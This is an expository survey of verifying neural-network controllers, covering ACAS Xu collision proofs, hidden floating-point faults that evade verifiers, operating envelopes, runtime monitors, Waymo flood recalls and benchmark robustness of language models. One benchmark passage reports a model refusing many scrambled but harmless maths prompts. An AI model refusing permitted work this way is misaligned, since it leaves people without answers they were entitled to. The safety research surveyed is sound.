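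The designers of ACAS Xu scored each possible advisory at 120 million combinations of conditions and stored the scores in a table. The table takes up more than 2 GB, too much for certified avionics. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, replaced it with neural networks about a thousandth of the size. The version that most researchers study has 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 units. The system has seven inputs:

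- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the policy's own heading
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the policy's own
- the speed of the policy's own aircraft
- the speed of the intruder
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The last two inputs determine which of 45 networks runs, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. That network reads the other five inputs and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The aircraft follows the best-scoring advisory, and about a second later the system chooses again.

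### Rounding the state and working backwards

Most earlier proofs about these networks covered open-loop properties, such as that the network commands a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the closed-loop system avoids collisions. They counted a near mid-air collision as a collision, which occurs when the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation.

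The exhaustive analysis used a version of the system with one change: it rounds the state to a grid before a network reads it. The grid steps were initially 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second (ft/s) in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. The aircraft still move continuously, but the network gives the same advisory everywhere in a grid cell. Running the network once therefore determines its advisory for the whole cell, however large or complicated the network is.

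Without rounding, this is much harder. MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, an example for its 2026 software, divides one network's input range into 248,832 boxes and tries to prove that the network gives the same advisory throughout each box. It succeeds for 35.5% of the boxes, and the advisory in all of those is "clear of conflict".

With the rounding in place, Bak and Tran used a form of backward reachability:

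1. Divide all possible collisions into small sets. Only relative position and heading matter, so the intruder can always be at the origin, flying east. The first grid gave 1,267,200 sets, which together cover every combination of speeds, headings and last advisory, for both level encounters and those with changing vertical separation.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. The turn rate is constant during that second, so the motion is linear and a computer can reverse it.
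3. Run the networks on every rounded state that overlaps this earlier set. Keep the parts where a network would have issued the advisory that led to the collision, and discard the rest.
4. Repeat from the parts that remain. If none remain, the rounded system cannot reach that collision. If a part extends beyond 60,760 feet, where the system switches on, an encounter can begin there and end in the collision.

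Rounding can create a collision that the original system would avoid, so Bak and Tran took a starting point from each dangerous path and replayed it without rounding. If the aircraft stayed apart, they halved one grid step and tried again. They prove that this process eventually ends with either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a collision in the original system.

### Collisions within a minute

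The analysis usually found a collision in less than a minute, and these collisions also happened in the original system. In one case, the policy's aircraft flew at 140 ft/s and the intruder at 1,113 ft/s. The policy commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but its aircraft was too slow to get clear. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might prevent this.

Another collision is more worrying because the policy caused it. An intruder flying at 1,100 ft/s approached from behind and to the left of the policy's aircraft, which was flying at 114 ft/s. Given the paper's starting values, the two would have passed about 4,260 feet apart if both had flown straight. But the policy began turning its aircraft right when the intruder was 54,540 feet away and kept it turning right until they were 254 feet apart.

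A third collision involved a slower intruder, flying at 390 ft/s. Shortly before the collision, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft. At that point the direction input jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, although the intruder has hardly moved. Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the collision.

### How much simulation had missed

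Julian and colleagues had evaluated their networks in millions of simulated encounters with sensor noise, and the networks did better than the original table on most measures. According to Bak and Tran, the simulated probability of a collision was about 1 in 10,000, but the simulations could not separate the policy's faults from the effects of noise. Such evaluations usually compare the number of collisions with and without the system, so a policy can do well while causing some collisions, as long as it prevents more.

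For a closer comparison, Bak and Tran ran their own simulations without noise, drawing speeds and directions uniformly from the full operating range. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million level encounters, in which both aircraft stay at the same altitude, and 100 more in which the vertical separation shrinks. The level batches averaged 17.07 collisions each, and the others averaged 0.07.

| Speeds in collisions | 150 million random simulations | Backward analysis |
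|---|---|---|
| Highest own speed, level | 452.3 ft/s | 881.6 ft/s |
| Lowest intruder speed, level | 927.6 ft/s | 390.1 ft/s |
| Highest own speed, vertical separation shrinking | 343.0 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

In the simulated level collisions, the policy's aircraft was typically slow and the intruder fast, with average speeds of 133 and 998 ft/s.

Simulation showed that the system was unsafe. About one level encounter in 88,000 ended in a collision, so even a much smaller test would probably have found one. But simulation was a poor guide to which encounters were dangerous. An evaluator who looked only at the roughly 1,700 level collisions might have wrongly concluded that the policy was safe against any intruder slower than 900 ft/s.

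The missed collisions are rare among encounters sampled this way. None of the 150 million level simulations produced a collision with an intruder below 900 ft/s, so the zero-failure bound limits such collisions to about 2 in 100 million encounters. Supporters of the statistical view could reasonably accept that risk if real traffic resembled the sample, but it may contain far more encounters at ordinary speeds than a uniform sample does, and the bound would then not apply. The missed case with the slow intruder involved speeds of about 66 and 231 knots, ordinary for a small drone and a light aircraft, while all the collisions found in simulation involved intruders flying at about 550 knots or more.

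The comparison is weaker for encounters with shrinking vertical separation. An average of 0.07 collisions per batch amounts to only about seven in total, too few to show how fast the policy's aircraft could be flying when it collides. Bak and Tran also compared their method only with uniform random sampling. A guided search, such as adaptive stress testing, might have found some of the collisions at higher speeds.

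### What the proof covers

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried to prove safety for faster aircraft. They limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, used a finer grid, and checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. They found no path to a collision. But 1,000 ft/s is about 1,100 kilometres per hour, faster than airliners cruise, so the proof doesn't cover most unmanned aircraft.

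When they lowered the speed range to between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, the proof failed. After refining the grid, they found a collision in the original system at 964.1 ft/s. The final separation was 498.5 feet, just under the 500-foot limit, so a tiny change in the encounter might have prevented the collision. By contrast, the aircraft that turned back into the intruder's path ended well inside the limit.

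The successful proof applies only to the system with rounding. On the finer grid, rounding can shift the position given to the network by up to 125 feet along each axis, which can change the aircraft's path near a boundary between two advisories. The original networks could therefore still cause a collision at these speeds. A manufacturer would have to install the rounding in the aircraft to rely on the proof. Bak and Tran suggest that this could help with certification, though it would usually make control slightly worse.

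They also assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A collision found under these assumptions could still happen, because a real intruder can fly straight, but a proof under them doesn't cover intruders that turn or sensor readings that are late or inaccurate.

The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,200 ft/s would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. The analysis would probably catch most of these cases, because it covers every starting position, including those from which the same encounter runs half a second earlier or later. But it could miss some, because the policy might choose a different advisory in the shifted encounter. Bak and Tran say established methods could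 extend the analysis to continuous time.

Relaxing the other assumptions makes a proof take more computation. An earlier analysis by Julian and Kochenderfer could allow for sensor error and pilot delay, but it covered a simplified system with both speeds fixed and took 227 CPU hours. Bak and Tran's method proved safety at the same speeds for larger networks in 60.6 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors, which is up to about two CPU hours. However, their proof covered only the rounded system under ideal conditions.

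### When the arithmetic differs

A proof about a network usually treats its weights and outputs as exact real numbers. The computer that runs the network rounds every result to a fixed number of digits, so the order of operations can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Doing the subtraction first gives 1, and in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic both orders give 1.

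Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used sums like this to hide faults in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. They tested eight verification tools, one of them in three configurations, on four hidden faults. Every tool missed at least two, although its calculation was correct for the ideal network.

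These faults were deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary networks often fail this way. In a network nobody has tampered with, rounding errors should matter mainly where two advisories have almost equal scores. Bak and Tran's method is less vulnerable to these errors because it runs the networks instead of bounding their outputs. An evaluator could rerun the same rounded states on the flight computer and compare the advisories. However, the sets of earlier positions come from a separate numerical calculation, which has its own rounding errors.

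A more direct solution is to verify the program that will actually run. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that software verification tools do not scale well to large networks, so engineers must use idealised models or testing instead.

In a closed loop, a small numerical difference can grow if it changes an advisory. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues used two tools to analyse ten level encounters with the ACAS Xu networks. Both tools proved all ten safe. This is compatible with the collisions Bak and Tran found, because each encounter had fixed speeds and a limited set of starting positions. But simulations of the same encounters in the two tools differed by up to 1,100 feet for an intruder approaching from behind, more than twice the collision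 limit. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest that the tools may have solved the equations of motion differently.

### When the model is wrong

The same study illustrates a larger problem with proofs, which hold only for the system their equations describe. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues updated the advisory every two seconds, while Bak and Tran updated it every second. A proof for one update rate doesn't apply to the other, even if the networks are identical.

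Simulators have the same weakness. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes two networks that drove flawlessly in simulation but had many counterexamples under formal analysis. It traces the disagreement partly to how the simulator chose starting conditions and modelled other drivers. A specification document supported the formal model in that case, but the paper notes that sometimes the formal model is the one that is wrong.

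Only tests on hardware can show whether the model used for simulation or exhaustive analysis is accurate enough. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) verified policies in a model, then tested them by balancing a pole on a real cart. One policy oscillated persistently, while another kept the pole stable with little error. The oscillating policy added learned corrections to a conventional controller, and the paper's other experiments suggest that such policies are more sensitive to differences between the model and the machine.

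An evaluator can treat these differences as Lin and colleagues treated camera errors, by proving safety for every difference up to a limit. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) shows how to bound the gap between simple equations and a detailed simulator that includes randomness. The paper leaves measuring the gap to the real system to future work, so the result still depends on the simulator being close to reality.

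### What later work changed

Most closed-loop proofs cover only a limited period of operation. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) removed that limit for VerticalCAS, the simplified vertical system. Other researchers had already proved which manoeuvres keep the aircraft safe indefinitely, so the method only has to check that the network always chooses one of them. It either proved safety or listed all the counterexamples in 47 to 300 seconds.

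Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) question whether neural networks should replace the ACAS Xu lookup tables. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, they compared five of the 45 networks with the original tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of states where the tables called for a turn. An average over all states would largely hide the lower agreement on turns, because most states need no turn.

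Boniol and colleagues replaced each of the five tables, one for each previous advisory, with a decision diagram, a network of yes-or-no questions that gives exactly the same advisories. Each diagram takes up 1.8 to 2.8 MB, compared with 944 MB for a table. The diagrams store the best advisory but not the scores, so they cannot yet handle several intruders at once.

An exact copy also keeps any faults in the original. Boniol and colleagues found that four of the ten properties that researchers commonly use to test the networks fail somewhere in the tables. Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so it is unclear whether the tables would have avoided the same collisions.

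In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) kept the networks but added a list of corrections covering every grid point where a network disagrees with the table. In flight, the system rounds the state to the nearest grid point and checks the list before using the network. The rounding that Bak and Tran had used for their analysis thus becomes part of the system, so the policy can receive only inputs that its developers have already checked. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several of EASA's objectives, including LM-16.

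Rounding removes the policy's untested inputs, but the aircraft still moves continuously between grid points. The guarantee is only that the policy agrees with the table. A closed-loop analysis would still have to show that following the table avoids collisions. The horizontal system that Christensen and colleagues built also fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 ft/s, which excludes all the collisions that Bak and Tran describe. Each of its networks covers 53,792 grid points, while Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu standard would need about 1.2 billion.

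## What tests can show about conditions outside the envelope

Christensen and colleagues built a corrected collision avoidance system whose advisories have been checked only for aircraft flying at 200 feet per second. If an intruder flies at 250 feet per second, the corrections no longer apply. Every tested system has such limits and may cross them in service. An evaluator can test how the system behaves outside its limits, or require it to detect that it has crossed them and hand over control.

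### Leaving the tested conditions

Suppose a delivery drone's declared envelope allows loads up to 10 kg and winds up to 15 m/s. If the wind reaches 18 m/s, a listed parameter has left its range. If ice forms on the rotors and the envelope doesn't list icing, an unlisted parameter has changed. Or the drone may carry 8 kg in a 12 m/s wind, though testers tried heavy loads only in calm air. That combination is inside the declared envelope, but no test comes close to it.

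*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses the term "hyperpolation" for predicting the effect of a parameter that never varied in the data, such as air temperature in the takeoff example.

### What counts as inside the data

For unusual combinations, the evaluator needs a definition of "inside the data", and the common definitions give different answers. Suppose the testers flew the drone many times in only three conditions: no load in calm air, 10 kg in calm air, and no load in a 15 m/s wind. The table compares two new conditions, using distances calculated with load and wind each scaled to run from 0 to 1.

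| Definition of "inside" | 5 kg, 6 m/s | 8 kg, 12 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Each value within its tested range | Inside | Inside |
| Within the convex hull of the tests | Inside | Outside |
| Within 0.5 of a test | Outside | Outside |
| Within 0.7 of a test | Inside | Outside |
| Within 0.85 of a test | Inside | Inside |

The hull includes 5 kg at 6 m/s even though nobody tested anything near it, and the distance-based answer depends on the chosen radius. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) mentions kernel density estimation as an alternative. This method places a small bump of probability on every data point and adds up the heights of the bumps at the new condition. A low total means there is little data nearby, but someone still has to choose the width of the bumps.

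With many parameters, the hull becomes almost useless. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) call a prediction interpolation if the new point lies in the hull of the data, and extrapolation otherwise. They cite a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull unless the sample contains more than about 2^(d/2)/d points, which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions.

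*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that volume in high dimensions concentrates near the boundary. With five parameters, 59% of a box-shaped envelope is at least 5% of each parameter's range away from that parameter's limits. With 100 parameters, only 0.003% is, so nearly every operating point is close to at least one limit.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same effect in real images. They described ImageNet photographs by features from a trained network. With 10 features, 90% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images, compared with 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. They concluded that falling outside the hull does not indicate poor performance, since image classifiers work well anyway.

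Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argued that earlier work had measured in the wrong space. He compressed the activity of 128 neurons into eight or even four numbers while keeping the classifier's accuracy. In that smaller space, most test images lay inside the convex hull of the training data.

The choice of space can affect whether one condition lies between two others. For example, a wind direction of 45° lies between 0° and 90° when direction is recorded as an angle. When it is recorded as two components, 0° becomes (1, 0), 45° becomes (0.71, 0.71) and 90° becomes (0, 1), and the point for 45° is not on the line between the other two.

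Other papers defend the plain hull. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) argues that using a function outside the hull of its data is extrapolation by definition. *Over-parameterization* (2022) adds that image classification requires significant extrapolation even with 64 features, though the extent of that extrapolation is limited. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) describes a compromise that enlarges the hull by a margin, but someone still has to choose the margin.

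Bonnasse-Gahot also found, more usefully for an evaluator, that closeness to training images predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did. The result comes from small image classifiers, not control policies, but it supports measuring how far a condition is from the nearest tests.

### Whether to test past the boundary

Some engineers hold that nobody should make claims about a policy outside its envelope. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) calls for every learned component to come with a written contract. The contract lists the assumptions under which the component should work, including its operating domain, and the component reports "unknown" when an assumption fails. Avoiding claims outside the envelope is appealing because the conditions there are unlimited, so no set of tests could cover them all.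 If testers covered some of them thoroughly, the developer could extend the envelope to include them.

Others want tests beyond the boundary because systems will cross it anyway. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), robots in the real world will inevitably meet unfamiliar conditions in which their behaviour becomes unreliable. Tests under such conditions can show whether a policy gets worse gradually or fails suddenly.

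*Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* (He, Yu and colleagues) describes a network that steers a taxiing aircraft along a runway using camera images. The developers had trained it on simulated images from 9 a.m. Its success rate stayed high until about 1 p.m. and then dropped sharply, because the aircraft's wing now cast a shadow on the runway. A tester who stopped at noon would have had no warning of the drop. Similarly, a speck of dirt on the camera lens did little harm in most positions but caused large errors near the horizon or the front wheel.

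A policy still needs tests outside the envelope when the system relies on a handover, because the handover takes time. Suppose the wind rises by 2 m/s every second. If the monitor needs 1.5 seconds to confirm that the wind has passed 15 m/s, and the switch takes another second, the old policy is still flying the drone when the wind reaches 20 m/s. Someone has to either test the policy in winds up to 20 m/s or set the alarm at 10 m/s and lose the part of the envelope above that.

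### Monitors and fallback controllers

The simplest runtime monitor is a range check, which compares each listed parameter with its limits. It would catch an 18 m/s wind but accept both conditions in the table. Unusual combinations can be caught by a density score or by a distance score, which measures how far the current condition is from the nearest training or test condition. Two camera images can differ in most of their pixels and still show the same scene, so some monitors compare the network's internal activations instead.

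The ensemble disagreement score is the standard deviation of the estimates that several separately trained networks give for the same quantity. The networks learn to give similar estimates where training data are plentiful, but their estimates may differ elsewhere. They can also agree and all be wrong, for instance when the parameter that has changed is not one of their inputs.

After an alarm, something has to take over. Zheng and colleagues recommend Simplex, in which a learned controller normally runs the system and a switch can pass control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. The simpler controller is verified only for certain states, so the switch has to happen before the system leaves them. If ice on the rotors caused the alarm, the equations used in the proof may no longer hold because they assume clean rotors, and the fallback would then be outside its own envelope.

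### How well monitors work

*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, by Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), describes a monitor for a walking humanoid robot. The monitor estimates whether a separate balancing policy could bring the robot to a stable stand within three seconds. It switches to that policy if recovery looks doubtful or a disagreement score shows that the state is unfamiliar. For each row of the table, they ran 4,096 simulated trials, pushing the robot for a random time up to the stated maximum. The "degraded" walking policy had noisy sensors that sometimes cut out.

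| Walking policy | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Runs with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Healthy | 0.15 s | 2.98% | 2.59% | 9.2% |
| Healthy | 0.30 s | 12.21% | 8.94% | 20.2% |
| Degraded | None | 35.01% | 10.55% | 93.3% |
| Degraded | 0.30 s | 47.75% | 20.75% | 94.8% |

The monitor helped the degraded policy most, preventing about one fall for every four runs in which it switched. For the healthy policy with pushes of up to 0.15 seconds, it prevented about one for every 24, and the difference in falls could be due to chance. Feng and colleagues report that the monitor predicted every fall, so the remaining falls happened despite an alarm. Under the strongest pushes, the robot's torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a confident prediction.

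This monitor also had a coverage problem, because the simulated runs it learned from at first included few states from which the robot could only just recover. Feng and colleagues trained a second policy to push the robot into unfamiliar states and added the results to the training data. On a test set of states following hard pushes, the monitor then recognised 89% of recoverable states, up from 67%. About 6% of the states it classed as recoverable were not, although the walking trials used a stricter threshold. In simpler test systems, the second policy never reached some recoverable states, so the monitor's training data did not include them.

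*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether acting on an alarm helps. It ran two vision-language-action models on the altered tabletop tasks of LIBERO-Plus, saved the simulation every few steps and reran it from each saved state. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 runs. Only 14 of these had a saved state from which simply continuing had at least an even chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, releases what it is holding and pulls back, raised the number to 34. In the other 32 runs, even a perfectly timed alarm would not have given either response an even chance.

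They also calculated when stopping a run early and restarting it is worthwhile. One monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress, caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, on average at step 133 of 220. Stopping there saved 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets under the paper's assumptions. A false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, which cancelled the savings from about 14 correct alarms. Because successful runs outnumbered failures by six to one, the monitor could have interrupted at most 1.01% of successful runs and still avoided a net loss, but it interrupted 7.25%.

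This was a demanding test for a monitor, because every failure was a timeout. If failures damaged the robot or hurt someone, many more false alarms would be acceptable. Even here, a monitor based on the network's activations sometimes gave a net benefit when the researchers weakened the policy so that it failed more often.

The activation monitor's false-alarm rate is more troubling for an evaluator. The researchers set the monitor's threshold to interrupt 5% of successful runs, but it interrupted an average of 26.5% on held-out data. A threshold chosen under one set of conditions can therefore be badly wrong under unfamiliar ones, which is where people need the monitor.

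Alarms also often came too late. For failures that OpenVLA-OFT could still have avoided by continuing, the last chance to recover typically came at step 44. Every monitor raised most of its alarms after the last chance to recover. But in OpenVLA-OFT's runs, alarms raised at random times were also too late about 73% of the time, so the short window for recovery explains much of the delay.

*Progress Probes P^2* (2026) measures a monitor by its false alarms and its average detection time. That average covers only the failures the monitor detects, so a monitor that catches a few obvious failures early and misses the rest would look fast. An evaluator also needs to know what share of failures the monitor misses.

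False alarms also accumulate. If a monitor checks ten times a second and has a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm at each check, it will raise 3.6 false alarms an hour on average. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) presents a monitor that checks whether a learned barrier function still satisfies its condition, and limits the probability of any false alarm during a whole episode. This limit doesn't cover missed violations, so the evaluator still has to measure how often they occur.

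### Waymo's cars on flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), says the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reported that the flood washed the car into a creek without injuring anyone. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim remedy, narrowed the approved scope of operation, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding.

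A month later, a car entered floodwater in Atlanta despite the new limits and got stuck. Waymo monitors official weather alerts, but the road flooded, putting it outside the operating envelope, before the National Weather Service had issued an alert. The company's other internal triggers had not taken effect either, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

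Stopping was not always safe either. A passenger told the Atlanta newspaper AJC that her taxi first got stuck while trying to pull over for safety at a flooded church (*waymo atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026)). Waymo did not answer the paper's question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main, which no weather alert would predict.

Waymo then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already paused it in San Antonio. In TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith called the pause responsible but said "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather". He expected Waymo to need data from such conditions, probably from supervised driving.

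Waymo's San Antonio service returned in September with better flood detection and faster weather alerts, according to CultureMap's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). In November, Waymo paused service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Narrowing the envelope probably kept cars away from some floods, but Waymo could not reliably tell when a car was about to leave the envelope.

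### Looking for parameters that nobody listed

Analysts use hazard analysis to look for missing parameters before they cause a failure. They can start from an accident, such as an aircraft leaving the runway, and work backwards through its possible causes. In another common method, HAZOP, they take each quantity in the design and apply prompts such as "more", "less", "late" and "other than". For the takeoff component that Kaakai and colleagues imagined, they could ask why the wings might produce less lift than expected at a given speed. One possible cause is thin air, and air gets thinner as it warms. The developers can then add temperature to the list of parameters and test it.

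The cases above give only limited evidence that this works. He and colleagues listed possible faults and adverse conditions for their taxiing aircraft, including dirt on the lens, fog, snow and a blown tyre, but they discovered the effect of the wing's shadow in ordinary simulated runs at different times of day. Varying a broad condition such as the time can therefore expose a parameter that nobody has thought of, if the simulator reproduces its effects. In San Antonio, the hazard was already known, since the car could detect deep water. The car responded wrongly to it, and a longer list of parameters would not have fixed that.

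An evaluator can estimate how many relevant parameters a hazard analysis has missed by having two teams work independently. If they find n₁ and n₂ parameters, with m in common, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ ÷ m. With 20 and 15 parameters and 10 in common, the estimate is 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are probably still missing, though the calculation can't identify them. The estimate assumes that each team's chance of finding a parameter doesn't depend on whether the other found it. But both teams will tend to find the obvious parameters and overlook the obscure ones, so the true number missing is likely to be higher.

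## Whether benchmark scores of general AI models hold between test items

Developers test language models, and the agents they build on them, with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If a model solves 95% of 1,000 maths problems, the evaluator still has to judge how it will do on problems outside the set. An aircraft's untested conditions can be placed relative to the tested ones, since a mass of 10.5 tonnes lies halfway between 10 and 11. Tasks have no agreed coordinates, so nobody can say how far fixing a database bug is from drafting a contract, or what lies between them.

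An evaluator could avoid this problem by drawing tasks at random from those users will bring, because the statistical bound on the failure rate does not depend on distances between tasks. Benchmark authors rarely have such a sample, so they must decide which untested tasks are close to the tested ones. Researchers have tried varying single items, rating what each task demands, and timing how long people take to do it.

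### Varying a single item

GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school maths problems. The GSM-Symbolic benchmark turns 100 of them into templates whose names and numbers can change. Within a template, the numbers serve as coordinates, so one test item can lie between two others. If a model solves a problem with 12 boxes and with 20 but gets it wrong with 15, it has failed to interpolate in the strict sense. Rewording a problem or adding an irrelevant fact also creates a nearby item, but not one that lies between two others.

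Older models often failed on slight variations of test items. The accuracy of Llama-2-70B-chat differed by 45 points between its best and worst prompts, according to the review of earlier work in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026). *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) notes that one added clause cut accuracy on GSM-Symbolic by up to 65%, but reports that stronger, newer models are largely unaffected by several kinds of change.

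In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this sensitivity remains. They tested 14 configurations of recent models, running each one at least five times on every problem. Besides paraphrases and GSM-Symbolic, they used problems with a new story but the same calculation, such as a spreading fire in place of a spreading plague. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the configurations.

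| Change to the problems | GPT-5, medium effort | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1, minimal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −2.0 |
| New names and numbers | −1.3 | −2.2 | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| New story | −2.6 | −3.4 | −3.5 | −4.7 |
| New names, numbers and story | −7.6 | −8.7 | −6.7 | −11.3 |

Paraphrasing lowered no configuration's score by more than about 2.5 points, so the extreme sensitivity to wording seen in older models has mostly disappeared, at least on these problems. Combining changes still lowers scores by more than the sum of the separate drops. GPT-5's score fell 1.3 points with new names and numbers and 2.6 with new stories, but 7.6 with both. Fei and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed two conditions at once for a robot model.

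The score drops on new stories depend partly on how Singh and colleagues selected the stories. To make the test harder, they removed many variants that three other models all solved. Suppose a model scores 95% on the original problems and 95% on the new versions, with 99% on the easier half and 91% on the harder half. Removing the easier half would produce a 4-point drop, even though the new versions are no harder for the model overall. The average relative drop for combined changes was about 28% with the strictest filter, compared with 8% to 13% with the moderate filter used in the table.

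A change that looks large can also affect scores less than one that looks small. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of every word or writing the text in a zigzag, and told the models how to decode each one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still performed well, but Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the scrambled prompts. The open models did worse. Their accuracy fell by up to 54% on average, and by up to 100% for some kinds of scrambling.

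Yet *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that ordinary typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's score in "thinking" mode by an average of 14.7 points. The two studies used different tasks and settings, so their results aren't directly comparable. A plausible reason for the difference is that a reader can undo a scramble exactly, while a typo can destroy information. The number of altered characters is a poor measure of distance between tasks, because it would put scrambled text much further from the original than text with typos.

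Average scores also don't show how reliably a model passes any one item. Suppose a model scores 95% on each of ten versions of a benchmark. It passes 95% of items in all ten versions if it fails the same items each time, but only about 60% if its failures fall on items at random in each version. An evaluator who wants to know whether a pass carries over to nearby items needs to measure the share of items the model passes in every version.

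### Rating what a task demands

Item response theory, a method used for exams such as the SAT, places models and tasks on one scale. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of solving a task of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of solving a task of difficulty 2. On this scale, a task lies between two others if its difficulty is between theirs. However, the method calculates a task's difficulty from results on that task, so it can't place a task that nobody has run.

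In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) predicted the difficulty of tasks in four coding benchmarks from each task's description, reference solution and tests. They scored their predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. Their predictor reached 0.76 to 0.84 on held-out tasks and 0.67 to 0.74 on two held-out benchmarks, while a model fitted to the actual results reached 0.91 or more.

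AUC overstates how well a predictor estimates task difficulty, as Krsteski and Meyer (2026) explain in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*. Strong agents succeed more often than weak ones, so a method that gives every task the same difficulty can still achieve a high AUC (0.715 in their data). Over 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks, the rank correlation between predicted and measured difficulty was 0.40 when the predictor had seen other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.23 when it had not. A correlation of 0.40 accounts for only about 16% of the variation in rank.

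Poor predictions can still help find problems in a benchmark. Krsteski and Meyer suggest checking tasks that turn out much harder than predicted, because they may be impossible or have a faulty scorer. Tasks that turn out much easier may have been in the models' training data.

#### Eighteen scales instead of one

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") rates each test item from 0 to 5 on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. It can therefore show that a model is good at logic and poor at chemistry, which a single difficulty scale can't. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, and five people checked a sample of the ratings. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it solves half the items.

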